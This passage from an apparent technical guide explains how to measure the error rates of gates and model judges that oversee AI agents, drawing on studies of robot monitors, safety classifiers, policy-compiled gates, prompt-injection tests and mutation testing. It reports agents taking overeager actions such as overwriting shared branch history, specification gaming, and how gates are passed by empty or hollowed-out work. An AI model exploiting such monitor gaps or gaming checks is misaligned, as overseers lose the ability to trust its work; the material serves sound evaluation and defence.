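The useless gate and the good one differ by less than one percentage point of agreement. Agreement was also misleading for the verification detector described above, which matched the first reviewer on 67 of 81 runs (83%) but had a kappa of only 0.29. The reviewer found real verification in just 6 runs, so a detector that never reported any would have agreed with the reviewer 93% of the time. The reviewer confirmed 4 of the 16 runs in which the detector reported verification.

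Kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with the share of violations in the sample. The third gate in the table has a kappa of 0.77 when 2% of actions are violations and 0.94 when half of them are, even though its miss rate and false-block rate are the same in both cases. A sample with extra risky actions can therefore inflate kappa. Kappa is a useful warning sign, but a later user of the gate needs the two error rates.

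### A robot monitor checked mostly where it fired

*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) audits a monitor for simulated robots that handle household objects. The monitor reads the positions and contacts of objects from the simulator and checks them against rules about the order of events, for example that a robot must keep a stable grip on an object until releasing it. The researchers used the monitor to compare seven robot-control models, so errors in it would affect the comparison.

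The researchers first ran the monitor on recordings of people completing the tasks by remote control. Each check applied one rule to one run. On RoboCasa365, a set of kitchen tasks, the monitor reported a violation in 0.73% of checks on the human recordings, against 6.6% for the control models. On LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, the rates were 0.10% and 0.8%. The researchers expected a few violations because people do sometimes knock a fixture or put an object down hard. They thought a rate of exactly zero would have suggested that the monitor was failing to detect violations.

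The eightfold and ninefold gaps show that the monitor responds to something that differs between the people and the models. They don't establish its miss rate, because a monitor that missed nine in ten violations in both groups would produce the same ratios.

A reviewer then examined all 81 violations reported on the human recordings, along with 19 checks that the monitor had passed, and confirmed the monitor's result every time. This is strong evidence against false alarms on those recordings, because the review covered every alarm. It is much weaker evidence against missed violations, and Huang and colleagues call the review of passes a small spot-check. On RoboCasa365, the monitor reported 73 violations at a rate of 0.73%, which implies about 10,000 checks, and the reviewer looked at nine of the passes. If 1% of the passes were wrong, the monitor would have missed about 100 violations,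 more than it caught, but nine randomly chosen passes would still all be correct 91% of the time.

The reviewer could also see the monitor's verdict and the evidence for it, and all 100 cases came from the human recordings. The control models make mistakes and retry in ways that people rarely do, so the monitor's error rates may differ on the models' runs, which were the study's main subject.

Another difficulty is that a set of labels made up mostly of alarms can favour a monitor that reports too many violations. A monitor that reported a violation on every check would have matched 81 of the 100 labels. Huang and colleagues ran into this problem when they varied the monitor's thresholds, so they also counted how many verdicts changed across 6,680 checks to detect any setting that reported far more violations.

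### When the labels are doubtful

Some actions have no agreed label. In the preprint *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested a gate for coding agents on 125 actions, many of them chosen to be hard, such as disguised commands and harmless commands that look alarming. Turan labelled all the actions alone, marking 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as forbidden. The gate scored the clear cases for risk with simple rules and the rest with a language model, and it stopped any action whose score reached a threshold. To stop every action that Turan considered dangerous, the gate had to stop nearly all the safe ones too.

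To see how contestable the labels were, Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one concerned with strict compliance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.52, usually considered moderate. The majority verdict matched Turan's own label 74% of the time. These figures suggest that a second person might have labelled a good number of the actions differently, but they don't measure disagreement between people, because the prompts gave the three reviewers different attitudes to risk. Disputed labels are especially a problem when the gate must have zero misses, because the threshold then depends on whichever "dangerous" action has the lowest score, and a dispute over that one label can decide the result.

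Real people can disagree even more. Adeniji and colleagues had two reviewers judge whether agents had verified a calculation, and the reviewers' kappa with each other was only 0.29, about the same as the detector's kappa with the first reviewer. When reviewers agree this little, a low score for the detector may reflect an unclear question as much as a bad detector. A validation should therefore report the reviewers' agreement with each other alongside their agreement with the gate.

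Labelling errors distort the miss rate most when violations are rare. Agent B, from the earlier example, proposed 10 violations in 10,000 actions, and its gate missed 5% of violations. Suppose that reviewers labelled all 10,000 actions and wrongly marked 1% of the permitted ones as violations. They would add about 100 false violations to the 10 real ones, and the gate would have allowed nearly all of the false ones. Its apparent miss rate would be about 90%. A second reviewer should therefore read every apparent miss before it goes into the miss rate, in addition to the random sample of agreements. If some cases remain in dispute, the analyst can calculate both error rates twice, counting those cases first as violations and then as permitted, to check whether the conclusion depends on them.

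### Anthropic's published error rates

Anthropic has published several error rates for auto mode, along with the number of cases each is based on. Most of these rates appear above. The intervals, calculated here from the rounded percentages, show that some are more reliable than others.

| Cases | Number | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by employees | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked | 0.3% to 0.5% |
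| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% missed | 8% to 30% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed | 4% to 7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% missed | 9% to 13% |

Of the three sets of violations, the 52 overeager actions are the closest to ordinary use, and Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate on them "the honest number". But the cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set excludes violations that nobody noticed. If the gate tends to miss the same violations as people, its true miss rate is higher, and a confidence interval does not account for that. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but treated the user's request as consent. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a shared code branch. Human reviewers could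 easily disagree on such cases too, so a good labelling guide would have to define what counts as consent.

The interval for the testers' commands assumes 1,053 independent cases, and would be wider if many testers saw the same command. Anthropic also reports that auto mode missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, down from 12% before Anthropic strengthened the gate. Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks the set contained, so readers can't calculate an interval.

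The choice of denominator can also change a rate. In Ji and colleagues' test, auto mode wrongly blocked 19.8% of all permitted actions. According to BestHub, it wrongly blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions that reached the judge.

Willison, a programmer who commented on the August results, said he worried more about prompt injection than about accidents. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection with 72 attacks, each tried ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. This doesn't show that the gate's miss rate is zero, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode. The models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks, which left the gate very little to stop.

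The same test shows more clearly what a gate can add to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time when the model had full access and 5.8% of the time when it ran behind Codex's gate, Auto-review. If the agent otherwise behaved the same in both conditions, the gate let through about three in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded without it. A competitor of OpenAI paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards.

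## Checking the gate against a model's judgements

People can label a few hundred actions carefully, but an agent may propose thousands in a day. A model judge can label the whole log, and it can be larger and slower than any model the gate could use, because the agent doesn't wait for its verdicts. It is also cheap to run. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. Rescoring all 4,324 test items with a new version of Jev cost 14 cents.

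When a model judges the gate's decisions, its verdicts serve as the reference, so its mistakes distort the gate's measured error rates. If the gate allows a violation and the judge also fails to flag it, the tester doesn't count the miss. If the judge wrongly flags a permitted action that the gate allowed, the tester counts a miss that never happened. Before relying on a judge, a tester needs to know how often it agrees with people on the same kind of case, and which of these two mistakes it makes more often.

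### Which way a judge errs

Hu, in *Safety-Flag*, gave 13 models about 1,400 texts from seven existing safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and asked for a decision to flag each one or not. Most of the models were small and open. Five of them show how much the errors differ:

| Model | Benign texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
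| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |

Llama was right on 54% of the texts and OLMo on 68%. Llama flagged nearly everything and OLMo missed more than half of the harmful texts, but you can't see either problem from accuracy alone.

None of the five models would be safe to use unchecked where violations are rare, for the same reason that human labelling errors matter most there. If 200 of an agent's 10,000 actions were violations and a perfect gate blocked only those, a judge with GPT-5.4-mini's error rates would make the gate appear to miss more than 85% of violations.

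The direction of error can also depend on the prompt. Hu tried two prompt changes with four models on three benchmarks. Rewording the instructions reversed the direction in one of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed it in four, all with Gemma or OLMo. A judge's measured error rates therefore apply only to the model and prompt tested.

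Models trained to detect harmful content raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models did on average, but one of them, ShieldGemma, missed half of the harmful texts. Its built-in policy covers only four types of harm, fewer than the benchmarks cover. An operator would have the same problem if their policy forbade things the judge wasn't designed to detect.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on material closer to an agent's work, including code and reasoning traces. Its 3,010 cases form pairs, one with misbehaviour and one without, for the same request. Across most of the models, lower miss rates came with higher false-alarm rates, and open models missed more than proprietary ones. The researchers also trained a small open model on 153,581 examples of misbehaviour. This improved its results on similar cases but didn't reliably help with kinds of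 misbehaviour it had not seen.

The benchmark probably overstates how well the models judge borderline cases. For "specification gaming", where a model does what a task literally asks but defeats its purpose, Yang and colleagues kept a case only if two experts agreed that it was gaming. For harmful requests, they took the labels from an older dataset in which people had chosen the better of two answers, but both answers in a pair may break a policy, or neither may.

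### What people found when they checked the judges

For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) sent harmful requests to three chatbots in English and Hausa, a West African language. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which of the 1,440 answers were unsafe. Two safety experts then labelled 270 answers, and the judge matched the human label on 234 (86.7%). Said and Sani report a false-negative rate of 9.6% for the judge, which they interpret as one missed violation in ten.

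The 9.6% figure divides the 26 violations the judge missed by all 270 answers, but a miss rate should divide them by the number of violations. The experts confirmed 94.4% of the judge's "unsafe" labels (its precision). The remaining labels were ten false alarms, which implies about 168 confirmed violations. Adding the 26 missed violations gives a total of about 194, so the miss rate was about 13%.

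The reported false-positive rate of 3.7% has the same problem. It divides ten errors by all 270 answers, but only about 76 of those were safe, so the judge wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe answers. It undercounted violations in this sample only because most of the answers were violations. In a log where 98% of actions are permitted, the same two error rates would make it greatly overcount them. The judge's stated confidence averaged 0.99, which gave no indication of these errors.

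*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer a request that it should refuse. Two of the researchers labelled 240 answers and, after settling 47 disagreements, counted 74 refusals, 58 cases of harmful compliance and 108 ambiguous answers in between. On the 132 clear cases, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (78%), Llama Guard 102 times (77%) and a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark 88 times (67%). Calling every answer safe would have matched it 74 times (56%).

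These scores don't estimate how the judges perform on ordinary answers. Park and colleagues deliberately included many cases on which the judges disagreed, which lowers the scores, and excluded the 108 ambiguous answers, which probably raises them. They also don't report misses and false alarms separately, so GPT-4o's 29 errors could be either kind or a mixture. The design is good for finding where judges fail, but someone who wants to use GPT-4o as a reference would still need a random sample and both error rates.

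### How NOMOS turns a written policy into a gate

Both audits concern answers in a chat. Judging a tool call against a company's policy is a different task, because the verdict may depend on a booking date or on what the customer agreed to ten messages earlier. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) is a preprint in which three employees of the company Corners test their own system. It compares a gate for tool calls with two references.

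NOMOS converts a written policy into rules that code can apply. It splits the policy into clauses, and a language model then translates each clause into candidate rules of the form "block this tool when this condition holds". The model chooses each condition from a fixed list that programmers have already coded. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights when the booking is in basic economy. The model does the translation five times, and the system keeps the candidates that a majority of the attempts produced.

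The system checks each rule against the list of available tools before adopting it. One clause in a shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating. Other candidate rules relied on information that the relevant tool never receives. Because of such defects, the system repaired or rejected 37% of 79 candidates for an airline's policy and 13% of 53 for the shop's. It ended up with ten airline rules and five retail rules. In a separate run with all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

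A rule can pass these checks and still be wrong. One telecoms policy required checking that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that ended successfully.

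At run time, the gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim that "the user has approved this" doesn't affect its decision. The gate decides in microseconds without calling a model. For comparison, the researchers built a second gate in which a language model reads the whole dialogue before each change to the database. This second gate did about as well on task success, but conversations took 74% longer.

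### Violations and task success

The researchers tested the gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, with a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, as the agent. They ran 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each. To count violations, they wrote separate sets of 16 airline rules and 11 retail rules by hand and applied them to every executed action that changed the database.

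| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed changes | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violations among them | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Runs that completed the task | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Completed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The airline agent did better with the gate, probably because a forbidden change to a booking usually also makes the task fail. The gain in completed runs is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 point worse to 18 points better, but the gain in the share of tasks completed on two, three or four repeated attempts was statistically significant. In retail, the small drop in completed runs could be due to chance. The retail gain in the last row shrinks from 6.8 points to 0.7 if the policy is read as letting a single "yes" from the customer cover several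 announced changes.

The violation rates in the table are shares of executed changes, so they differ from the gate's miss rate, which is the share of violations it fails to refuse. In a replay over the conversations recorded without the gate, its rules would have refused 228 of the 234 airline violations and 151 of the 188 retail ones, so the miss rates are 2.6% and 20%. The retail rules missed a larger share, mainly because the compiled set left out some clauses and didn't apply others to every relevant tool.

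Yu and colleagues also tested the gate against planted instructions in a banking benchmark, using the benchmark's record of whether the attacker's goal had been reached as the reference. Attacks succeeded in 46.5% of 288 runs without the gate and in none with it. In eight of the gated runs, however, the planted instruction caused the agent to pay someone the user had paid before. The policy allows such payments, and the benchmark doesn't count them as successful attacks. A reference can therefore be correct by its own definition and still leave out an outcome that the user would care about.

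### Two references for the gate's refusals

Judged by the hand-written rules, nearly all of the gate's refusals were justified. When the researchers replayed the gate over all the conversations recorded without it, the rules also refused all 228 airline calls and 153 of the 159 retail calls that the gate refused.

A strong model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave a very different picture. The researchers showed it the full policy and the conversation leading up to each refusal, but only for conversations in which the agent had completed the task without the gate. There were 43 such refusals for the airline and 66 for the shop. The judge would have permitted 21 and 36 of them, about half. The researchers then checked the reasons against the records:

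| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals shown to the judge | 43 | 66 |
| Judge would have permitted | 21 | 36 |
| of which: one "yes" for several changes | 18 | 30 |
| of which: records support the gate | 0 | 6 |
| of which: gate was wrong | 3 | 0 |

Most of the disagreement between the gate and the judge is over how to interpret one clause of the policy. The gate requires a new confirmation before every change, while the judge accepted one confirmation for a group of changes that the agent had announced together. Labelling cannot settle this until the policy's owner decides what the clause means.

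The three airline errors came from a misreading of the policy, which lets a basic-economy passenger upgrade the cabin while keeping the same flights. The gate blocked every use of the tool for changing flights on basic-economy bookings. The hand-written rules could not expose this mistake because one of them applied the same condition to the same tool. In the conversations without a gate, the rules counted ten cabin changes as violations although those changes broke no other rule. The rules agreed with the gate on all 228 refusals partly because both contained this mistake.

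The judge once made the same misreading as the gate and upheld its refusal of a cabin upgrade. The researchers therefore count a fourth wrongful refusal, which is not among the 21.

The two comparisons also covered different sets of refusals. The hand-written rules were applied to refusals in all the conversations. In the airline case, most of those conversations had gone wrong, so justified refusals were common. The judge was given only refusals that would have interrupted a successful conversation, where wrongful refusals are most likely. That sample is good for finding mistakes but not for estimating how common they are, so the result does not show that half of all the gate's refusals are unjustified. A review of refusals alone gives neither a false-block rate nor a miss rate.

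The researchers had already used the same judge to audit the hand-written rules on 160 changes to the database, 60 of which the rules had marked as violations. When the judge saw only the clauses that the rules cover, the two agreed on 51.6% of the cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.02, which is no better than chance. The researchers reviewed the 77 disagreements and found that 43 were about how to read the confirmation clause and 30 came from factual errors by the judge, such as ruling that a booking made 23 hours earlier was outside the 24-hour cancellation period. In three, the hand-written rules had missed a violation, and one remained unresolved.

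Those three cases revealed two gaps in the retail rules, one of which was a failure to check whether a refund went to an allowed payment method. When the researchers fixed the gaps and recounted, the retail violation rate with the gate more than doubled, from 3.3% to 6.9%. The judge made too many errors to be a good source of final labels, but it helped the researchers find where the rules needed correcting. The audit did not re-examine the cases on which the judge and the rules agreed, so it would have missed any errors they shared.

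### When the gate and the judge make the same mistake

Comparing a gate with a judge works best if their mistakes are independent. Suppose that out of 100 violations, the gate misses 20 and the judge misses 15. If their mistakes are independent, the gate will miss about 20% of the 85 violations that the judge recognises, so the comparison gives the right miss rate. But if the gate misses all 15 violations that the judge misses, it misses only 5 of the other 85, and its miss rate appears to be about 6%.

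Lee, Moon and colleagues measured this overlap for Jev. Their set-up accepts Jev's verdict when its confidence is at least 0.93 and sends the rest to a stronger judge, so the dangerous errors are the confident ones, which the stronger judge never checks. On 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, Jev confidently passed 30, or 11.2%. Two open safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, had similar rates of 10.9% and 12.4%. Llama Guard shared 15 of Jev's 30 errors and WildGuard shared 16, compared with the three or four expected for each if the errors were independent.

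Someone who checked Jev against Llama Guard would therefore underestimate Jev's misses. Llama Guard did not confidently pass about 238 of the harmful answers, but Jev confidently passed 15 of those. Even if people correctly resolved every answer on which Llama Guard was unsure, Jev's miss rate would appear to be 6.3% instead of 11.2%. The two models' errors were not independent, even though the models came from different developers.

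Larger models didn't solve the problem. The researchers used Jev's scores as a reward for training chatbots, and two people later labelled 200 answers from the end of training. Ten of these were harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. No language-model judge the researchers tried, including the most capable ones, caught more than one of the ten. The sample is tiny, but it comes from the answers that matter most, because training had already removed much of the harm that Jev could detect. By another model's count, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 main training runs, but it made up a larger share of the remaining harm in most of them.

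Agreement among several judges can fail in the same way. In the single-author preprint *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models from three companies which conditions in a policy a fixed check could settle, such as "keep logs for 24 months", and which required judgement, such as "the disclosure is adequate". When all four models called a condition from financial or AI regulations checkable, they were right 97% of the time. On the rules of a credit agent already in use, they were right only 83% of the time (7 errors in 41 conditions). Calling every condition in that rule set checkable would have been right 67% of the time.

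The models' individual biases explain the difference. On the regulations, some models called too many conditions checkable and others too few, so a condition that all four called checkable was usually safe to treat as such. On the agent's rules, all four tended to answer "checkable". For example, one rule forbids the agent to set a field called customer_consent_logged to true without explicit consent. Code could read the field, but the agent fills it in, so the check would only confirm what the agent reported.

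Rhodes also tried generating a check for each of 173 conditions from the EU's AI Act and keeping the checks that agreed with a reference judge. Checks that agreed more often in one set of cases also agreed more often in new ones, with agreement rising from 30% to 77%. But the share of conditions that were truly checkable varied between 56% and 79% without rising steadily. For 16 of the 43 conditions with perfect agreement in the initial cases, the judge always gave the same verdict, so matching it was easy. The evidence is limited because a language model also assigned most of the "true" labels for the regulations, but it shows how a check can reproduce a judge's verdicts without doing what the policy requires.

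Asking the same model again does not solve the problem. Rhodes had a model extract the facts for each check five times. The consistency of its answers did not distinguish the checkable conditions from the others, because the model often gave the same answer every time to a question that required judgement.

The most obvious reason for two systems to make the same errors is that they share a model, but the evidence for this can be thin. Said and Sani found that their Gemini judge rated 26% of a Gemini chatbot's answers safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% safe. They call this gap "kinship bias". Both judges rated 40% of a Claude chatbot's answers safe. The comparison used 150 answers from three chatbots, so if the answers were split evenly, the gap for the Gemini chatbot is four answers out of 50.

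Sharing a prompt or evidence with the gate can undermine the judge's check as much as sharing a model. A judge that receives the gate's rules instead of the policy will repeat any omissions in those rules, such as the one about cabin upgrades in the hand-written airline rules. A judge that receives only the gate's evidence can't detect that the agent invented a job name or recorded consent that nobody gave. The reference judge should therefore receive the original policy and the tool results, even if the gate can't access those results. It should not receive the gate's verdict or reasons.

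### Sending the right cases to people

The judge is most useful for deciding which actions people should read. Before the judge labels anything new, the tester finalizes its prompt and runs it on actions that people have already labelled, to measure its miss rate and false-alarm rate in the scenario. The tester repeats this test whenever the model version or prompt changes. The judge then labels the log, and the tester sorts the actions into four groups by the judge's and the gate's verdicts.

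Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 200 are violations. The gate misses ten of the violations (5%) and wrongly blocks 1% of the permitted actions. The judge wrongly labels 1% of the permitted actions as violations. It correctly labels 90% of the violations that the gate catches, but only four of the ten that the gate misses.

| | Judge: violation | Judge: permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Gate blocks | 172 actions (171 real violations) | 116 actions (19 real violations) |
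| Gate allows | 101 actions (4 real violations) | 9,611 actions (6 real violations) |

Taking all the judge's verdicts as correct would give the gate a miss rate of 101 in 273, or 37%. Reviewers should read all 217 disagreements without seeing either verdict, mixed with actions from the two groups where the gate and the judge agreed, so that they can't assume every case is disputed. They would find that only 4 of the 101 apparent misses are real. Counting only those 4 would give a miss rate of 4 in 194, or 2%. That is less than half the true rate, because it leaves out six misses among the actions that both the gate and the judge allowed.

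To find those six, reviewers also need to label a random sample of the actions on which the gate and judge agree, weighted by group size as before. But violations are so rare that a sample of 300 from the 9,611 allowed actions has only a 17% chance of containing any. If it contains none, those 9,611 actions could still include up to about 95 violations, and the gate's miss rate could be as high as 34%. Reviewers can narrow that range by sampling more heavily where violations are likely, but to show that a miss rate is as low as 5%, they need many more violations than ordinary traffic provides.

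## Testing the gate with planted violations and known-good cases

Ordinary traffic contains too few violations to show that a miss rate is low, so testers can add their own. A planted violation is a test case built to break the policy, so the tester knows the right verdict in advance. For the email assistant, it could be a message containing an invented colleague's medical details, addressed to someone outside the approved list. The tester submits it as the agent would submit a real proposal, but puts a dummy email tool behind the gate so no email is sent if the gate allows it.

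### Three basic controls

Laboratories check a diagnostic test by running it on samples whose status they already know, and the same approach works for a gate. The gate must refuse a known violation, which rules out a gate that allows everything, and pass a known-good case, which rules out one that blocks everything. An empty or do-nothing case must not pass.

A known violation and a known-good case are most informative when they differ in only one respect. In the payment-cap example, the transfers of 80 and 81 differ only in amount, and only the second exceeds the cap. If the gate blocks both, the second block is not evidence that it applies the cap. The tester should also read the logged reason for each block. In the test by Jing and colleagues, most of Qwen3.5-9B's blocks came from malformed answers, so the gate could have blocked a planted violation and appeared to pass the test without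 the model evaluating it.

The empty case tests what happens when the material to check is missing. If an attachment fails to load, the judge may receive a blank text. A blank text contains no personal data, so the gate may allow an email whose contents nobody has checked. Tests that score the agent and the gate together have a similar weakness. If they treat the absence of violations as success, an agent that does nothing gets full marks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier review that found that τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had counted empty responses as successes.

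### Defects that the controls don't reveal

Passing these controls is only a minimum. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically builds tests to find where AI agents fail. A language model writes each test, including a simulated environment, an instruction, a reference solution and a checker that decides whether the agent did the task. The system then runs two controls: the reference solution must pass, and doing nothing must fail. A separate model, which can read the test but not change it, also reviews it for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions.

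Over 1,451 build rounds, 349 candidates failed the controls. The reviewer rejected 638 of the 1,102 that passed (58%). Its most common finding, in 565 rounds, was that the checker rewarded a shortcut that skipped the intended work. The controls can't expose this because neither the reference solution nor the do-nothing run uses a shortcut. In 323 rounds the checker didn't evaluate the requested outcome, and in 255 it imposed a requirement that wasn't in the instruction.

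The reviewer is a language model, so its 638 rejections are not confirmed defects. A gate could also pass both controls for the wrong reason. If the planted email contains an identity number and the known-good email contains no digits, a gate that blocks every message with a long number gets both right. It would still let through the message about the colleague by the window who has surgery on the 14th, because that message contains no long number.

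### How mutation testing works

Mutation testing produces a larger and more varied set of cases. It comes from software engineering, where developers insert small faults into a program to see whether its tests fail. To apply it to a gate, the tester starts with a permitted case that the gate accepts, makes an edit whose effect on compliance is known, and runs the gate on the edited case, called a mutant.

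Suppose the starting case is an email that proposes a meeting time to a supplier who is not on the approved list.

| Edit | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Add "Dana can't come, she has surgery that day" | Block | The judge misses personal data in ordinary prose |
| Put the same sentence in an attachment | Block | The gate doesn't check attachments |
| Add the sentence, but send the email to an approved recipient | Allow | The gate doesn't apply the approved list |
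| Change the meeting time | Allow | The gate reacts to irrelevant details |

The verdicts give a miss rate and a false-block rate for that set of mutants. Each mutant differs from its starting case only by the edit, so the edit is also a clue to why a verdict was wrong.

The label has to come from the edit, never from the gate's response. Some edits change nothing that matters, and software testers usually remove these "equivalent mutants" after comparing them with the specification. Automating this step by discarding every mutant that the gate treats like the original would give any gate a miss rate of zero, because it would also discard the violating mutants that the gate wrongly accepts. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) prove this in *Bounded Loops* and describe what happened when they ran mutation tests on their own gates.

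### 47 defects in a reviewed catalogue

Bounded Loops is software that has an agent work on a task until a gate accepts the result or the budget runs out. Its gates judge finished work instead of proposed actions, but they can make the same two errors. If a gate wrongly accepts a result, the task ends and is recorded as done. The catalogue contains 69 tasks, including correcting contracts, reconciling invoices, completing clinical notes and fixing code. All the gates had passed review and shipped, and the demonstration agent had reached an accepted result on every task.

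Bhardwaj and colleagues used two sets of mutants, both made from accepted results. For the first set, a program emptied the file or replaced its contents with whitespace or filler text. It also made edits that kept the work correct. To keep knowledge of the gates out of this program, an automated check rejects any version that imports a gate, reads a checker's source code, treats a task differently because of its name, or runs another program.

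Five AI coding agents wrote the second set. Each agent saw a task's prompt, its description and an accepted result, but not the checker. The agent then had to make an edit that met the requirement literally but defeated its purpose.

The study counts 47 gate defects. In 20 cases a gate accepted defective work, and in 14 more a gate still accepted defective work after a partial repair. In two cases a gate rejected correct work, and in 11 a gate reported that it could not run when it should have rejected the work. Some of these cases come from partly repaired gates, so there may be fewer than 47 faulty gates.

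Several of the most serious defects were checks that pass on an empty set. One task asked the agent to repair accounts that didn't balance. The gate checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. Both conditions hold when there are no transactions, so an agent could pass by deleting them all. The prompt prohibited deleting rows, but the gate didn't check for deletions. Both conditions are also true of good accounts, which helps explain why reviewers hadn't noticed the problem. The repaired gate also requires the original transactions to be present.

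Another gate was meant to catch invented legal citations. It built a search pattern from the abbreviations in a list of known law reports, the series in which courts' decisions appear, and checked only the citations that matched. When the researchers gave it the invented case *Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100*, it found no match because F.3d was missing from the list. With no citations to check, it passed the document. The email assistant's gate would have the same flaw if it looked for personal data only next to names in the staff directory, because it would never examine what an email says about customers.

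Some gates accepted work that kept its structure but lost its content. One checked that a runbook (a set of instructions for operating a system) had seven required headings, and accepted a runbook with nothing under them. Bhardwaj and colleagues fixed that gate but not three similar ones, one of which accepted a data-processing agreement with all its clause headings and no clauses. The program's edits couldn't reveal this defect because they removed the headings along with the text.

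The agents' edits were subtler. One kept the required heading in a confidentiality agreement but negated the obligation under it. Another deleted a goal that couldn't be measured instead of making it measurable. The 38 edits exposed 16 defects, four of them in a task that required every code module to have a test. The program could not make suitable mutants for this task because the requirement links two files and each of the program's edits changes only one.

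### Cases that dropped out of the count

The first version of the mutation test covered only 34 of the tasks. The test program could find a gate only if it was a purpose-built command. As a result, 24 tasks whose gates used a data schema, a test suite or a combination of checks produced no verdicts, and they weren't reported as errors or exclusions. The researchers had written a check to catch unjustified exclusions, but it used the same code to find gates and missed the same tasks. Fixing the problem raised coverage to 57 tasks. The first version had not tested the accounts gate that accepted an empty ledger.

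The researchers then found that 84 of the 233 mutants in the first set were marked "could not run". In all 84, the work was empty or malformed, and the checkers reported this as their own failure. Excluding these mutants left 149 in the denominator and seven tasks with no verdicts. The miss rate looked perfect because the difficult cases no longer counted.

Under the revised rule, if the agent was supposed to produce a file and it is empty or unreadable, the gate must treat it as bad work and reject it. The gate may report that it could not run only when someone has called it incorrectly or one of its own reference files is missing or unreadable.

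A test report should give the number of planted violations that the gate caught, missed and failed to judge. If a gate catches 60 out of 100, misses none and fails to judge the other 40, its miss rate is between 0% and 40%. When Bellibatlu and colleagues audited simulated tools, their denominator included the requirements they couldn't test. These were 96 of the 180 requirements for τ²-bench, the benchmark on which Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS.

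A security test can also pass because there is nothing to check. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 14 such tests in the test suite for their own software. One was meant to confirm that no tool accepted a file path. It still passed when the researchers disabled the code that registers tools, because there were no tools left.

### Why the repaired gates' perfect score meant little

After the repairs, the gates accepted none of the 171 violating mutants that the program made and none of the 38 that the agents wrote. The 95% upper bounds on the miss rate are 2.2% and 9.2%, from a formula that gives slightly higher values than the 3/*n* rule. The gates also accepted all 62 mutants that kept the work correct, so they weren't rejecting everything.

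Even the 2.2% bound is too low. The 171 mutants come from only 57 tasks, each edited in three ways that all erase the file's contents. A gate that rejects an empty file will probably also reject one containing only spaces, so these are not 171 independent tests. Counting each task once would raise the bound to 6.3%.

The more serious problem is that the researchers had repaired the gates using the same kinds of mutants they later used to score them. To find out how much this mattered, they left the gates unchanged and tried new edits that kept a file's structure but removed its content. These edits emptied lists and fields, deleted the text under headings, or replaced each function body in a program with an instruction to do nothing. The gates accepted 14 of the 60 violating mutants, a miss rate of 23.3% (95% interval 14% to 35%). Most misses came from checks that pass on an empty set, and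 three came from the legal-document gates that had not received the runbook fix.

The earlier zeros showed only that the old edits could reveal no more defects. The 23.3% isn't a general miss rate either, because it depends on which edits the researchers chose. But they recorded it before any further repairs, so it is better evidence about the gates as they stood. Testers can get similar evidence by holding back at least one new kind of mutant until all repairs are finished.

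How plausible the mutants look can matter even more. In *TEXT2NGAC*, Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn written access policies into formal permissions, and built a verifier to check the result. The verifier caught 99.7% of 918 mutants, including all 438 that granted too much access through a structural fault. But it caught only 37.7% of mutants that granted too much access in a plausible way. Such a mutant might give all healthcare staff a permission that the policy reserves for licensed staff. The 99.7% figure alone would badly mislead readers about these errors, which are the hardest for a human reviewer to spot.

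### When a model writes the tests

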